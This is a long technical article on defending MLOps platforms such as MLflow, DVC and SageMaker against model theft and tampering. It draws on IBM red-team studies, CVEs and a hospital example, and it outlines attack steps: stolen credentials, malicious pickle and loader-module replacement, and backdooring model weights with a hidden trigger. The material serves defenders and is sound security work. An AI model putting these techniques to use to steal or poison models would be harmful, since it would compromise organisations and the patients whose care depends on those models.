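In another scenario, the testers find an access token for the company's code-hosting service on a shared drive. They use it to change a project's training code, and an automated job or someone at the company then runs the new version. This gives the testers control of the training machine. Hawkins says the machine's environment variables often include credentials for other systems, such as an MLflow server. A DVC pipeline that strangers can edit carries the same risk.

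For the theft from MLflow, the testers used MLOKit, a program the team publishes openly. *Becoming the Trainer* (Hawkins, 2025), the slides of a talk on the same work, dates MLOKit's first version to January 2025 and its second to June. The second added MLflow and Amazon SageMaker to the three platforms already supported. MLOKit uses the same web interface as each platform's own software, so its requests look much like ordinary work.

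IBM also offers the tool to defenders, so they can simulate a theft and see whether anyone notices. Thieves can use it too, but it saves them little effort with MLflow, whose own client library can also list and download models.

### The rights needed on other platforms

Amazon SageMaker is a cloud service for training and running models, with its own model registry. In Hawkins's scenario, a thief finds a company's Amazon keys in a public GitLab account. The keys must have two of Amazon's ready-made sets of permissions for the theft to work. Read-only access to SageMaker lets the thief list the models and find where their files are, and read-only access to S3 lets the thief download them.

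Hawkins calls these the minimum privileges, but a company can write narrower permissions than Amazon's ready-made sets. A thief who knows a file's location needs only permission to read that file, while the ready-made set for S3 covers every bucket in the account. If the hospital gave that set to an analyst who only had to report on storage use, the analyst could also copy every model, unless a bucket's own rules prevented it.

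Stealing a model takes only read access, which may seem harmless to an administrator who worries mainly about damage. Other attacks in the study need more access, such as write access to S3 to replace a model, or full access to SageMaker to take over a notebook's machine.

The earlier study, Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, covers three other platforms. The attacker gets the credential in a different way on each of them:

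| Platform | How the attacker gets the credential | What the attacker copies |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Tricks a data scientist into approving the attacker's login | Models |
| BigML | Finds a key in a public code repository | Private datasets |
| Google's Vertex AI | Takes an access token from an engineer's workstation | Models |

On Vertex AI, MLOKit exports the model to a storage location that the stolen account can use, then downloads it from there. Defenders can watch for the export as an additional event.

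### What is known about real thefts

The IBM studies show that one ordinary credential can be enough to copy a model, but not how often this happens. Both assume that the attacker already has a valid credential or can get one. Hawkins doesn't report how many clients the team tested, how many attempts failed or how often the client's staff noticed. IBM also sells such tests, so it has a financial interest in the subject, although anyone with a test server can repeat the download.

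Hawkins and Thompson write that attackers are probably developing private tools for these platforms, but they give no examples. They mention a real attack on an AI framework in 2024 but don't link it to a stolen model.

Neither study reports a confirmed case of a criminal stealing weights from an MLflow registry or a DVC remote, and neither do the published accounts of the MLflow attacks in August 2026. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2022 NovelAI reported a breach of its code repositories, and its image models then circulated online. In 2023 somebody publicly shared the weights of Meta's LLaMA model shortly after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. The LLaMA leak is the closer parallel to theft with stolen credentials, because it apparently began with someone who had legitimate access.

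The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that registries are safe. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so nobody misses it. If the owner has not turned on logging for file reads, the theft may leave no record.

### One model file, three routes

Suppose a thief has stolen an MLflow password and a cloud key from Alice in the hospital's imaging group. The model file tumour-finder is in both MLflow's bucket and the group's DVC remote. The thief can download it through the MLflow server, straight from MLflow's bucket, or with "dvc pull".

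If the thief downloads the model through the MLflow server with proxied access, the download can appear in two logs. The server's request log can show the time, the thief's network address and the file. The bucket's log can show only that the MLflow server read the file under its own role, as it does for every user. The hospital can trace the download to Alice's account only through the server's log, and only if that log includes user names or someone can connect the network address with her.

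If the server gives the thief a signed link instead, the server's log shows the request for the link but not the download. The bucket's log shows the download coming from the thief's own address but under the server's role, because the server signed the link. MLflow introduced these transfers in version 3.15.0 and falls back to the proxy when a signed link isn't available. So an investigator has to check both logs even if the team has set up signed links.

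MLflow's newer mode that allows only signed links makes the bucket's log more useful, because the log then records every download of a run's or model's files with the address of the machine that received it. Trace attachments are an exception because, according to MLflow, they can still pass through the server.

A thief who downloads the model straight from the bucket bypasses the MLflow server, so the server has no record of the download. The bucket's log can show Alice's cloud identity, the thief's IP address, the program they used and the file's full path. This is the clearest record of the three, provided someone turned on logging before the theft.

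A thief who uses **"dvc pull"** needs a copy of the Git repository as well as the cloud key. DVC has no server and therefore no central log. The bucket's log can again show Alice's cloud identity and the thief's address, but it identifies the file only by its hash, as files/md5/3f/d1.... To find out what the thief took, an investigator has to search for that hash in Git's pointer files, including those in old commits, since the thief may have taken an earlier version. If the file is one of the 5,000 scans, the investigator would also need the folder's index. The Git host may have logged when somebody cloned the repository.

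| Route | Log of the download | Name in the log | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, proxied | Server's request log | Alice's, if the log format includes user names | The server normally prints requests, but without names |
| MLflow, proxied | Bucket's read log | The server's role | No |
| MLflow, signed link | Bucket's read log | The server's role | No |
| Straight from the bucket | Bucket's read log | Alice's cloud identity | No |
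| "dvc pull" | Bucket's read log | Alice's cloud identity | No |

None of these logs would help if the thief had Alice's laptop and copied the model from her DVC cache. The bucket's log might show when Alice downloaded it, but that would look like normal work.

A log identifies the credential that was used, not the person who used it. If the imaging group shares one cloud key, the log can't show which member lost it. Each person and each automated build should have a separate identity, even if their permissions are the same.

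Comparing the two logs can also reveal someone who has stolen the server's own credentials, for example through the webhook flaw of August 2026. The thief's downloads appear in the bucket's log under the server's role, but from an unfamiliar address and without a matching request in the MLflow log. Downloads by signed link also come from other addresses, so the hospital would first have to match those downloads with requests for links.

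### Turning on the log of file reads

Cloud providers normally record administrative changes, such as the creation of a bucket, without being asked. Individual file reads are far more numerous, and the three largest providers leave it to the customer to record them:

| Provider | Log of file reads | On by default? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CloudTrail data events | No | Long priced at $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage |
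| Amazon | S3 server access logs | No | Storage only |
| Google Cloud | Data Access audit logs | No | By volume, above a free allowance |
| Microsoft Azure | Storage resource logs | No | By volume, depending on where the logs go |

Amazon's server access logs are cheaper than CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in an account, but they can arrive hours late, and Amazon doesn't guarantee that they will include every request. CloudTrail is better for automatic alerts.

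For most teams that track models, the cost is small. If the hospital's build system downloads all 5,000 scans every night, logging those 150,000 or so reads a month in CloudTrail would cost 15 cents at that price. A training program that reads its images straight from a bucket can cost much more to log. Reading ten million images 50 times makes 500 million events, or $500. The hospital could limit the log to the buckets that hold models and confidential scans.

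These logs only cover events after they are turned on. The company also has to decide how long to keep them, because it may learn of a theft only months later, when its model turns up elsewhere. Storing the logs in a separate cloud account protects them from a thief who has gained control of the account that holds the model.

### IBM's detection rules

In January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. Hawkins has since published detection rules for Azure Machine Learning and SageMaker, and search terms for MLflow's log.

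The SageMaker rule for model theft raises an alert when one identity at one network address does all of the following within 24 hours:

- lists the models
- opens the details of a model
- downloads a file from S3
- requests a bucket's versioning setting, which determines whether S3 keeps old versions of files

By default, CloudTrail records the first, second and fourth of these but not the download, so the rule would never raise an alert. An administrator who installs it without turning on the log of file reads could wrongly take the lack of alerts to mean that no theft has occurred.

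A thief doesn't need the versioning setting to download a file. Hawkins doesn't explain why the rule includes it, but the reason is probably that MLOKit happens to request it. If so, the rule would miss a thief who used another program. It would also miss one who didn't list the models because they already knew the file's location, who waited a day before downloading, or who changed network addresses between listing and downloading.

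Ordinary users can trigger false alerts. A data scientist comparing two models will also list them, open one and download it. Suppose the hospital has 20 data scientists and each does this on ten days a month. If their software also requests the versioning setting, the rule would raise 200 alerts a month even with no thefts. If each alert took ten minutes to check, somebody would spend about 33 hours a month on them and would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

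The hospital could reduce these false alarms by adding what it knows about its own users:

| Additional condition | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| First download from this network address | A stolen key that someone uses from outside | A thief working from Alice's own machine |
| First time this person has downloaded this model | A billing analyst's account taking tumour-finder | Alice's account taking it |
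| Many different models in one day | A thief who copies the whole registry | A thief who wants one model |
| Any download of a decoy model | A thief who explores the registry | A thief who knows what to take |

The decoy is a worthless model with a tempting name that no program uses. It takes little effort to set up and should rarely cause a false alarm, although a backup job or a curious colleague might download it. A rule based on download counts should measure the number of different files or the total amount of data, since software often fetches a large model in many parts, each logged separately.

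The first part of IBM's rule doesn't apply to DVC, because a thief with the pointer files has no registry to list. The address and identity behind the reads are more useful than the number of reads, because a person setting up a new laptop may download as many files as a thief would. An automated build is easier to monitor than a person, because it normally reads the same data from the same machines. If someone uses the build's credential to download a model from a home internet connection, the credential should be revoked immediately.

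### Searching MLflow's own log

For MLflow, Hawkins suggests checking the server's log for the name MLOKit, searches for model versions, and requests that contain "get-artifact", which mark file downloads.

The search for MLOKit works only if the log records each client's user-agent string, which a thief can change. The second search also returns everyone who browses the registry for legitimate reasons.

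The third search misses some downloads. According to MLflow's source code, the server has several addresses for downloading files. Two of them contain "get-artifact", one for a run's artifacts and one for a model version's. The address for a logged model's files doesn't contain it, and this appears to be the address that lacked a permission check in CVE-2026-33866, so Hawkins's search would have missed the billing analyst's download. The client library uses another address for proxied downloads. Searching for "artifact" alone finds all of these, but also finds uploads and file listings, which someone has to remove from the results.

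The log also leaves out the contents of some requests. When Bob registered Alice's files under the name billing-test, he sent the source in the request body, which a normal web server log doesn't include. The log would show that someone had created a model version, but the hospital would need the MLflow database to find out which files that version pointed to.

According to MLflow's tracking server page, a central server makes access to data easier to "secure and audit". This is true in principle, because one machine handles all the requests. But MLflow's announcements for versions 3.15 to 3.18 don't mention a dedicated audit log, so in practice the operator has to build one from the web server's log.

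### Keeping both the log and the host-name check

Hawkins recommends starting MLflow with options that make the gunicorn web server log each request to a file. This advice made sense in mid-2025 because gunicorn keeps such a log only if the operator turns it on, according to the documentation of aiohttp, a Python web library.

IBM's advice for detecting thefts now appears to conflict with MLflow's. According to MLflow's page on network exposure, the host-name check needs the default web server, uvicorn, and doesn't work with gunicorn options. A team that followed IBM's advice could therefore lose its protection against DNS rebinding.

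The source code differs slightly from the documentation. In a version from mid-2026, MLflow starts its security checks for the older, Flask part of the server whenever gunicorn is loaded, so the check may still work there, at least in part. The documentation may be out of date or too cautious. An operator who has to keep gunicorn should test this by sending a harmless request with an invented host name and seeing whether the server refuses it. MLflow now warns operators who choose gunicorn that it recommends uvicorn.

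The simplest alternative is to keep uvicorn and change its log settings. MLflow passes uvicorn a standard log configuration, but the source code lets the operator supply another, which can add the time and save the log to a file. In an example on GitHub, uvicorn's usual log line contains only the network address, the request and the result, with no user name or client program name. Adding those two items would probably take custom code, since a contributor to an older GitHub discussion noted that uvicorn didn't support gunicorn's log format.

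A reverse proxy solves the problem better. An example in Gunicorn's documentation puts nginx, a common web server, in front of a Python application. Nginx closes connections that request an unknown host name and writes a log in the "combined" format, which includes the client program and the user name entered in a basic password login.

For the hospital, the setup would be:

```
user  -->  nginx                          -->  MLflow on uvicorn  -->  bucket
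           - writes the request log             - checks the password
           - refuses unknown host names         - checks the host name again
           - passes on the original host name   - checks permissions
```

The administrator starts MLflow without gunicorn options and adds the server's name to its list of permitted hosts. By default nginx replaces the host name when it forwards a request, so the administrator must configure it to pass on the original. Otherwise MLflow would check the same name every time and could not detect a false one. The firewall must also block direct connections to MLflow, because those would not appear in the nginx log.

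| Setup | User name in the log | Client program in the log | Host-name check |
|---|---|---|---|
| uvicorn with default settings | No | No | Yes |
| uvicorn with its own log file | No | No | Yes |
| gunicorn with IBM's options | Yes, with basic login | Yes | No, according to the documentation; perhaps partly, according to the code |
| nginx in front of uvicorn | Yes, with basic login | Yes | Yes |

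The user name in the nginx log is whatever the client sent. If the password was wrong, the name still appears, but with a result code that shows MLflow refused the request. With single sign-on, the name may be missing unless the hospital configures the proxy to record it from the login service.

Hawkins also recommends sending the logs to a central system that can compare them with other logs. This helps even a small team, because an intruder who controls the MLflow server could delete logs stored only there.

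### Expiry dates

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Research Highlights Vulnerabilities in MLOps Platforms* points out that API keys often have no expiry date, so a key published years ago may still work. Hawkins recommends setting an expiry date for every access token used for training systems.

A permanent MLflow password in a notebook has the same weakness. MLflow's client can send a token instead of a password, so the hospital's login service could issue tokens that last one working day, and the reverse proxy could check them. The testers in IBM's scenario could still have used a token that was valid that day, but not one from an old notebook. A training job that runs for a week would need some way to renew its token.

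### Multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It might have stopped IBM's testers from logging in to Azure Machine Learning as the data scientist, unless they had taken an active session from the workstation. It would not have protected the MLflow password in the notebook, because MLflow's basic login asks for only a username and password, and a script can't answer a prompt on someone's phone.

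The Azure attack in the first IBM study used device code phishing, in which the attacker starts a login and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's genuine login page. The victim may also complete the second login step, so requiring that step does not always stop the attacker from receiving the access token. Administrators can block this type of login, which exists for devices without a convenient keyboard. Few data scientists are likely to need it.

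Hawkins also suggests giving people a separate account for training systems. A thief who got into Alice's email would not automatically have access to her models. Alice would have to manage two accounts, though, and separating them would help little if she stayed logged in to both on the same laptop all day.

### Secret managers

A secret manager is a service that stores passwords and keys and gives them to authorized programs when they run. If Alice's notebook fetched its MLflow password from one, someone who opened the saved file on a shared drive or in Git would not find the password in it. The hospital could also change the password without editing every notebook.

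The secret manager might not have stopped IBM's testers. They had logged in as the data scientist, so they could probably have run the notebook to fetch the password. But the secret manager could have recorded that request and its time, giving the hospital another log to compare with the download. Alice also has to avoid printing the password in the notebook.

Hawkins also recommends allowing access to the storage only from approved network addresses. A thief who found Alice's cloud key on GitHub could then not use it from any other address. The testers might still have passed this check because they were already inside the company's network. People who travel or work from home would need a private network connection to reach their data.

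### Old models

Hawkins advises teams to delete model artifacts they no longer need so that thieves can't steal them. The hospital may have 60 versions of tumour-finder but use only two. An older version can be almost as valuable to a thief as the current one, and it may have been trained on scans of patients who later withdrew their consent.

Deleting an MLflow run or a DVC pointer file leaves the model in storage, so the group has to clean up both MLflow's bucket and the DVC remote.

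The hospital must keep some old models, for example so that it can explain a diagnosis from three years ago. The group could move these to an archive bucket that neither the MLflow server nor any data scientist's everyday credential can read. Data scientists would have to ask an administrator to retrieve a model, a small inconvenience for a file needed perhaps once a year. Any other read from that bucket would be a good reason for an alert.

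## Replacing a registered model with a malicious one

Someone who can overwrite a model file may be able to take control of every machine that loads it, because loading many kinds of model also runs code. Suppose the hospital has a prediction server that analyses new scans with tumour-finder and fetches the model from the bucket whenever it restarts. If an attacker has replaced the file, the server runs the attacker's code under its own account, with access to the incoming scans and any credentials on the machine. The build system and the data scientists' laptops also run the attacker's code when they load the model. JFrog compares this to installing a software package that runs a script during installation.

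### How loading a model runs code

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Some instructions name a Python function and the values to pass to it, and Python calls that function while reading the file. In an ordinary model file, these calls rebuild the model's tables of numbers, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. The commands run before the program receives the model, so inspecting the loaded model can't stop them.

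An attacker can also add such an instruction to the original pickle and leave the rest unchanged. Tumour-finder would still make its usual predictions, so its users would have no reason to suspect anything.

The security company HiddenLayer reported the danger of pickles in MLflow in *Cloudpickle and Pickle Load on Sklearn Model Load Leading to Code Execution* (June 2024). Its *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026) describes a way to run code without a pickle. An MLflow model is a folder containing a text file called MLmodel, which tells MLflow how to load the rest. For models in PyFunc, MLflow's general format for Python models, this file names a Python module and can name a folder of code to search first. An attacker can put a harmful module in the model's own folder and name it in MLmodel. Python runs the module's code as soon as MLflow imports it.

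This flaw, CVE-2026-79721, has a severity score of 8.6. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) lists every version since 0.0.1 as affected and gives no fixed version. A simple patch would be difficult because legitimate custom models use the same feature.

Even the list of packages that a model needs can be dangerous. OSV's *GHSA-r23q-823p-vmf7* (2026) describes CVE-2025-15379, a flaw with the maximum score of 10. When someone deployed a model with a setting that installs its packages into the machine's existing environment, MLflow read the list from the model's files, and an attacker could use it to run commands. A team therefore has to protect the whole model folder:

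| Part of the folder | When its code can run |
|---|---|
| A pickle | When a program loads the model |
| MLmodel and a Python module | When a program loads the model through PyFunc |
| The list of packages | When a vulnerable MLflow version prepares a machine to serve the model |

### Overwriting a colleague's model

CVE-2026-2651 let an ordinary MLflow user overwrite another user's model. The flaw was in multipart uploads, which transfer a large file in several pieces. The client asks the tracking server to start the upload, transfers the pieces, and then asks the server to have them joined. According to GitLab, the server did not check whether the user making these requests had permission to change the artifacts. The flaw affected servers with proxied access.

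Suppose the billing analyst has only the default READ permission on experiment 42. An ordinary upload should fail, but this flaw would let the analyst replace tumour-finder's model file with a multipart upload to its address. The bucket would accept the new file because the request came with the MLflow server's authority. The registry entry would stay the same, and the prediction server would run the new file after its next restart.

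An analyst with no permission on the experiment would have needed the file's address. On a server running 3.9.0, the analyst could have found it through the unprotected search for model versions (CVE-2026-2734). A separate server, role and bucket for the imaging group would have blocked the upload.

GitLab gives the flaw a score of 9.0, which accounts for damage spreading from MLflow to the machine that loads the model. Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mlflow package, versions [,3.10.0)* (2026) rates it medium. The higher rating fits the hospital better because a production machine there loads the overwritten file automatically. Both sources name 3.10.0 as the fixed version, but GitLab's version list gives a test release of 3.11.0, so upgrading to 3.11.0 or later is safer.

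### IBM's tests on SageMaker and Azure

An attacker who can write directly to the bucket doesn't need a flaw in the registry. Hawkins demonstrated this on Amazon SageMaker with stolen keys that had full access to S3 but only read access to SageMaker. The attack had four steps:

1. Look up the model in the registry to find the address of its files.
2. Download the files and look for a format that runs code on loading. This model contained pickles.
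3. Replace one pickle with a malicious one and pack the files into an archive again.
4. Upload the archive to the original address.

When someone deployed the model, the malicious pickle gave the attacker a command line on the machine serving it. The attacker never changed the registry entry, so an administrator who reviewed only the registry would have seen nothing unusual. An attacker who already knew the address would have needed only permission to write that one file.

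Hawkins's second test, on Azure Machine Learning, began with an access token that a data scientist had been tricked into granting. The token was enough to download a registered model, replace its pickle and upload the altered version to the model's storage. Hawkins writes that an attacker on the deployed machine can, for example, intercept the data that users send to the model or find credentials for other systems in the machine's environment variables.

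In both tests, Hawkins replaced the whole pickle file. A real user would probably notice that predictions had stopped, but Hawkins points out that an attacker could add code to the existing model instead.

IBM's detection rule for SageMaker looks for the same events as its rule for model theft, plus a file upload. It has the same blind spots, since CloudTrail doesn't record uploads to S3 by default either. The Azure rule uses subscription and resource group to match storage events with records of people viewing models. If it doesn't also match them by user, it could combine one colleague's download with another's upload and raise a false alarm.

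### A stored scorer that runs code

Like models, the scorers that MLflow stores can run code. Scorers grade the output of AI applications, and some come from outside libraries. CVE-2026-116692, published on October 27, 2026, let an attacker run code by having MLflow load a stored third-party scorer. Pentest-Tools' entry for it, *MLflow &lt;3.17.0*, has no description, but it links to the advisory for a fix listed in MLflow's release notes.

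According to Releasebot's copy of those notes, MLflow 3.17.0 requires the name of a scorer's Python module to exactly match a permitted name. Earlier versions checked only whether the module belonged to a permitted package. A package can contain many modules unrelated to scoring, and an attacker could presumably name one that did something dangerous.

Version 3.18.0 also tightened the loading of MLflow's built-in scorers. It added an experimental way to run a team's own scorer code in isolated containers, which according to MLflow have no network access or server credentials. An attacker's scorer could still produce false grades in such a container, but it should not be able to reach the bucket.

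### What MLflow does by default

MLflow now saves some models in safer formats, but by default it still loads models that run code. NewReleases' *pypi mlflow 3.11.1* announced the safer formats as options. According to its source code, MLflow now saves models from scikit-learn, a Python library for models such as random forests, in the skops format by default. MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* describes a safer default for PyTorch, a neural network library, as still to come.

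The default for saving doesn't stop an attacker, who can simply upload a pickle. What matters is which files the prediction server will load. Since version 3.18.0, an operator can set `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION` to false, and MLflow then refuses:

- pickles
- models that come with their own Python code
- everything loaded through PyFunc, since MLmodel names the module to run
- some models whose settings or custom components would run code

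This setting can block the attack that HiddenLayer described, but by default it does not, so that existing programs keep working. The hospital has to change it on each machine that loads models, because that is where the malicious code would run. Its programs would also have to load each model with the function specific to that model's type. MLflow's own command for serving models would stop working because it uses PyFunc.

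An older setting, `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION`, blocks only pickles. It also depended on a separate check in the code for each type of model, and the developers left some of these checks out. SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* reports that models from the statistics library statsmodels ignored the setting until version 3.15.0. According to Releasebot's notes, the developers added the check for the machine-learning library Paddle in 3.17.0. In 3.18.0 they corrected the PyTorch code, which had imported a module named by the model before checking the setting.

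Databricks skips most of these checks in its own computing environment, even when the operator has turned code execution off. According to MLflow, the managed artifact store there protects models from unauthorized changes. That doesn't stop a colleague with permission to upload models from uploading a malicious one.

### Weights that make a model misbehave

An attacker can also do harm by changing the weights, without running any code. For example, they could retrain a copy of tumour-finder to overlook tumours whenever a scan has a small white mark in one corner. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The new file has the same format and size as the original and contains only numbers, so a file scanner has nothing to detect.

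Testing may not reveal the change either. The hospital's test scans don't have the mark, so the model's accuracy on them might not change. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but answered most other questions normally. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing from outside will find.

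This attack takes more skill than replacing a pickle, and the attacker usually needs a copy of the weights and some suitable data. It doesn't give the attacker access to the hospital's machines. But safe file formats don't prevent it, so the hospital also has to control who can change the model and check that nobody has tampered with it.

### Safe formats

Safetensors is a format that stores only weights and their names, shapes and positions in the file. It has no way to name a function, so a program can read the weights without running code from the file. It works well for neural networks, but the program still needs code that defines the network's structure. If that code comes from the model's folder, an attacker who replaces the model can still get malicious code to run.

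A random forest is harder to store as plain tables of numbers. According to its documentation, skops can save such models because it checks the type of each object in a file and builds only objects whose types are trusted by default or by the user. If the hospital's model contains a custom type, somebody has to add it to the trusted list. A data scientist in a hurry might add every type that skops rejects, which would remove the protection.

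The safety of a model format also depends on the program that reads it. For example, PyTorch's loading function still reads parts of files in MLflow's safer PyTorch format as pickles. So when the operator has turned off code execution, MLflow first checks that each part contains only simple data. This check requires PyTorch 2.10 or later because the restricted pickle reader in older versions had known flaws.

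The format also requires users to supply an example input when they save a model, and a model saved on a GPU can't be loaded on a CPU. SHAP explainers, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction, still use pickles.

For a new project, a safe format is worth these inconveniences. An older model may need conversion first. The hospital should do this on an isolated machine, because converting a pickle usually requires loading it.

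### Scanners

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and looks for functions that an attacker might use. It is quick and can examine old models that a team can't easily convert to another format. But a scanner that blocks only functions known to be dangerous will miss others, because Python has so many.

Attackers can also exploit differences between how the scanner and Python read a file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The attackers had deliberately broken the pickles after the harmful instructions. The site's scanner failed on the damaged file and didn't flag it, but Python ran the instructions before it reached the damage. Later that year, researchers found that PickleScan, a widely used scanner, could miss a pickle with a file extension normally used for PyTorch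 files. PickleScan's developers have fixed that flaw.

The hospital should therefore reject any file that the scanner can't read completely. Allowing only the functions that the model needs is also safer than blocking a list of dangerous ones, though unusual models will then need manual approval. A scan of the pickle alone would miss CVE-2026-79721, so the hospital should also look for unexpected Python files and changes to MLmodel or the package list. No scanner of this kind can detect altered weights.

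### Bucket versioning and write-once storage

If the bucket keeps old versions, the hospital can restore tumour-finder after an attack and examine the malicious file. But as with a DVC remote, the prediction server would load the attacker's file until somebody noticed.

Write-once storage can prevent overwriting, subject to the limits of Amazon's Object Lock described for DVC. MLflow puts each newly trained model in its own folder, so the files of a finished model rarely need to change. Other artifacts do need to change, such as a table file that a training script rewrites to add rows during a run. The hospital could keep approved models in a separate write-once bucket so that these other files can still be rewritten.

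Neither measure stops someone who leaves the old files alone, registers a malicious model as a new version and moves the "champion" alias to it. To prevent that, the hospital has to limit who can choose the production model.

### Separate rights to upload and to promote

Data scientists need to upload new models every day, but few of them need to decide which one analyses patients' scans. MLflow can't grant these rights separately for one registered model, because EDIT permission covers both adding a version and moving an alias. The narrower permissions for model versions in 3.17.0 don't solve this, since they apply to all the registered models a user can access.

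The hospital could instead use two registered models, tumour-finder-candidate and tumour-finder. Data scientists would have EDIT on the first and only READ on the second. The files need the same separation, because registering an existing version under another name doesn't copy them. If both models pointed to the same folder, anyone who could overwrite the candidate's files could also change the production model.

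```
data scientists  -->  candidate bucket
                           |
                      promotion job: copies, scans and tests the model
                           |
                           v
                      approved bucket  -->  prediction server
                      (only the job can write)
```

The promotion job should test the copy in the approved bucket, so that nobody can swap the file between the test and its release. It then registers that copy as a version of tumour-finder. The MLflow server needs only read access to the approved bucket. With this arrangement, CVE-2026-2651 would have let the billing analyst overwrite a candidate but not the production model. (The hospital should test the registration step, because recent MLflow versions are stricter about the source of a model.)

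Someone other than the model's author should start the job. This protects against a single stolen password, but it delays urgent corrections when the second person is away. The job has to load a candidate model to test it, and should do so on an isolated machine that can't write to the approved bucket. Otherwise, code in a malicious pickle could take over the job and approve the model.

### How model signing works

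A digital signature lets the prediction server check that it has the approved files, even if an attacker can write to the bucket. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a standard method for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of its software on April 4, 2025. NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, had adopted the method by July 2025, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

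OpenSSF describes a signature that covers a whole set of files. For tumour-finder, the process would be:

1. After testing the model, the promotion job computes a hash of each file in its folder. The software supports SHA-256 and BLAKE2, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Unlike MD5, neither has publicly known collisions.
2. The job writes a manifest, a list of the files and their hashes.
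3. It signs the manifest. One signature protects every file on the list, including MLmodel and the package list.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged.
5. Before loading the model, the prediction server computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. It also checks that the signature is valid and comes from the promotion job.

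The job can sign with a private key or with a certificate that the hospital issues. It can also use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an account with a login provider, so nobody has to store a permanent key. The public Sigstore service records signatures in a public log, which could reveal that the hospital has released a new model. Signing with a private key avoids this, but the hospital has to protect the key.

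The check in step 5 must name the expected signer. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person verifying a model specifies both the signer's identity and the login provider. Without this, an attacker could replace the model and sign it with their own account, and the signature would still be valid.

Google (2025) says that signing lets users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. More precisely, it shows that the files haven't changed since someone with the right key or account signed them:

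| Attack | Does the check at loading stop it? |
|---|---|
| Overwriting a model file, MLmodel or the package list | Yes |
| Replacing the model and signing it under another identity | Yes, if the server expects a particular signer |
| Moving the alias back to an older signed model | No |
| Altering the model or its training data before signing | No |
| Signing with a stolen key or from a hijacked promotion job | No |

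A signature therefore doesn't make a pickle safe. If the promotion job signs a malicious file that its tests missed, the prediction server will load it. To reject an older model, the server also needs to know which version to expect. Red Hat notes that the format can include details such as the model's version, but the hospital would have to write the code that compares versions.

### Checking a signature with MLflow

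MLflow doesn't appear to support OpenSSF signatures as of late 2026. Its release notes from 3.15.1 to 3.18.0 don't mention them. In MLflow's documentation, "signature" means a description of a model's inputs and outputs, which doesn't protect against tampering.

The hospital can still add the check to its own program. The prediction server would download tumour-finder to a local folder, verify it with OpenSSF's software, and load the model from that folder. It must not request the model from MLflow by name again after the check, because MLflow could download a different copy from the bucket.

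Before version 3.18.0, MLflow added a small file to models downloaded from the registry. A strict check would probably reject the folder because the manifest didn't list that file, so the hospital would need to exclude the file from the check or upgrade MLflow.

Other users of the machine must not be able to change the folder between the check and loading. NVD's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026) describes such a flaw in MLflow before 3.11.0. On some systems with shared storage, MLflow put model files in temporary folders that other members of the same user group could write to. A group member could alter a pickle there after the download, and a signature check on the copy in the bucket would not have detected the change.
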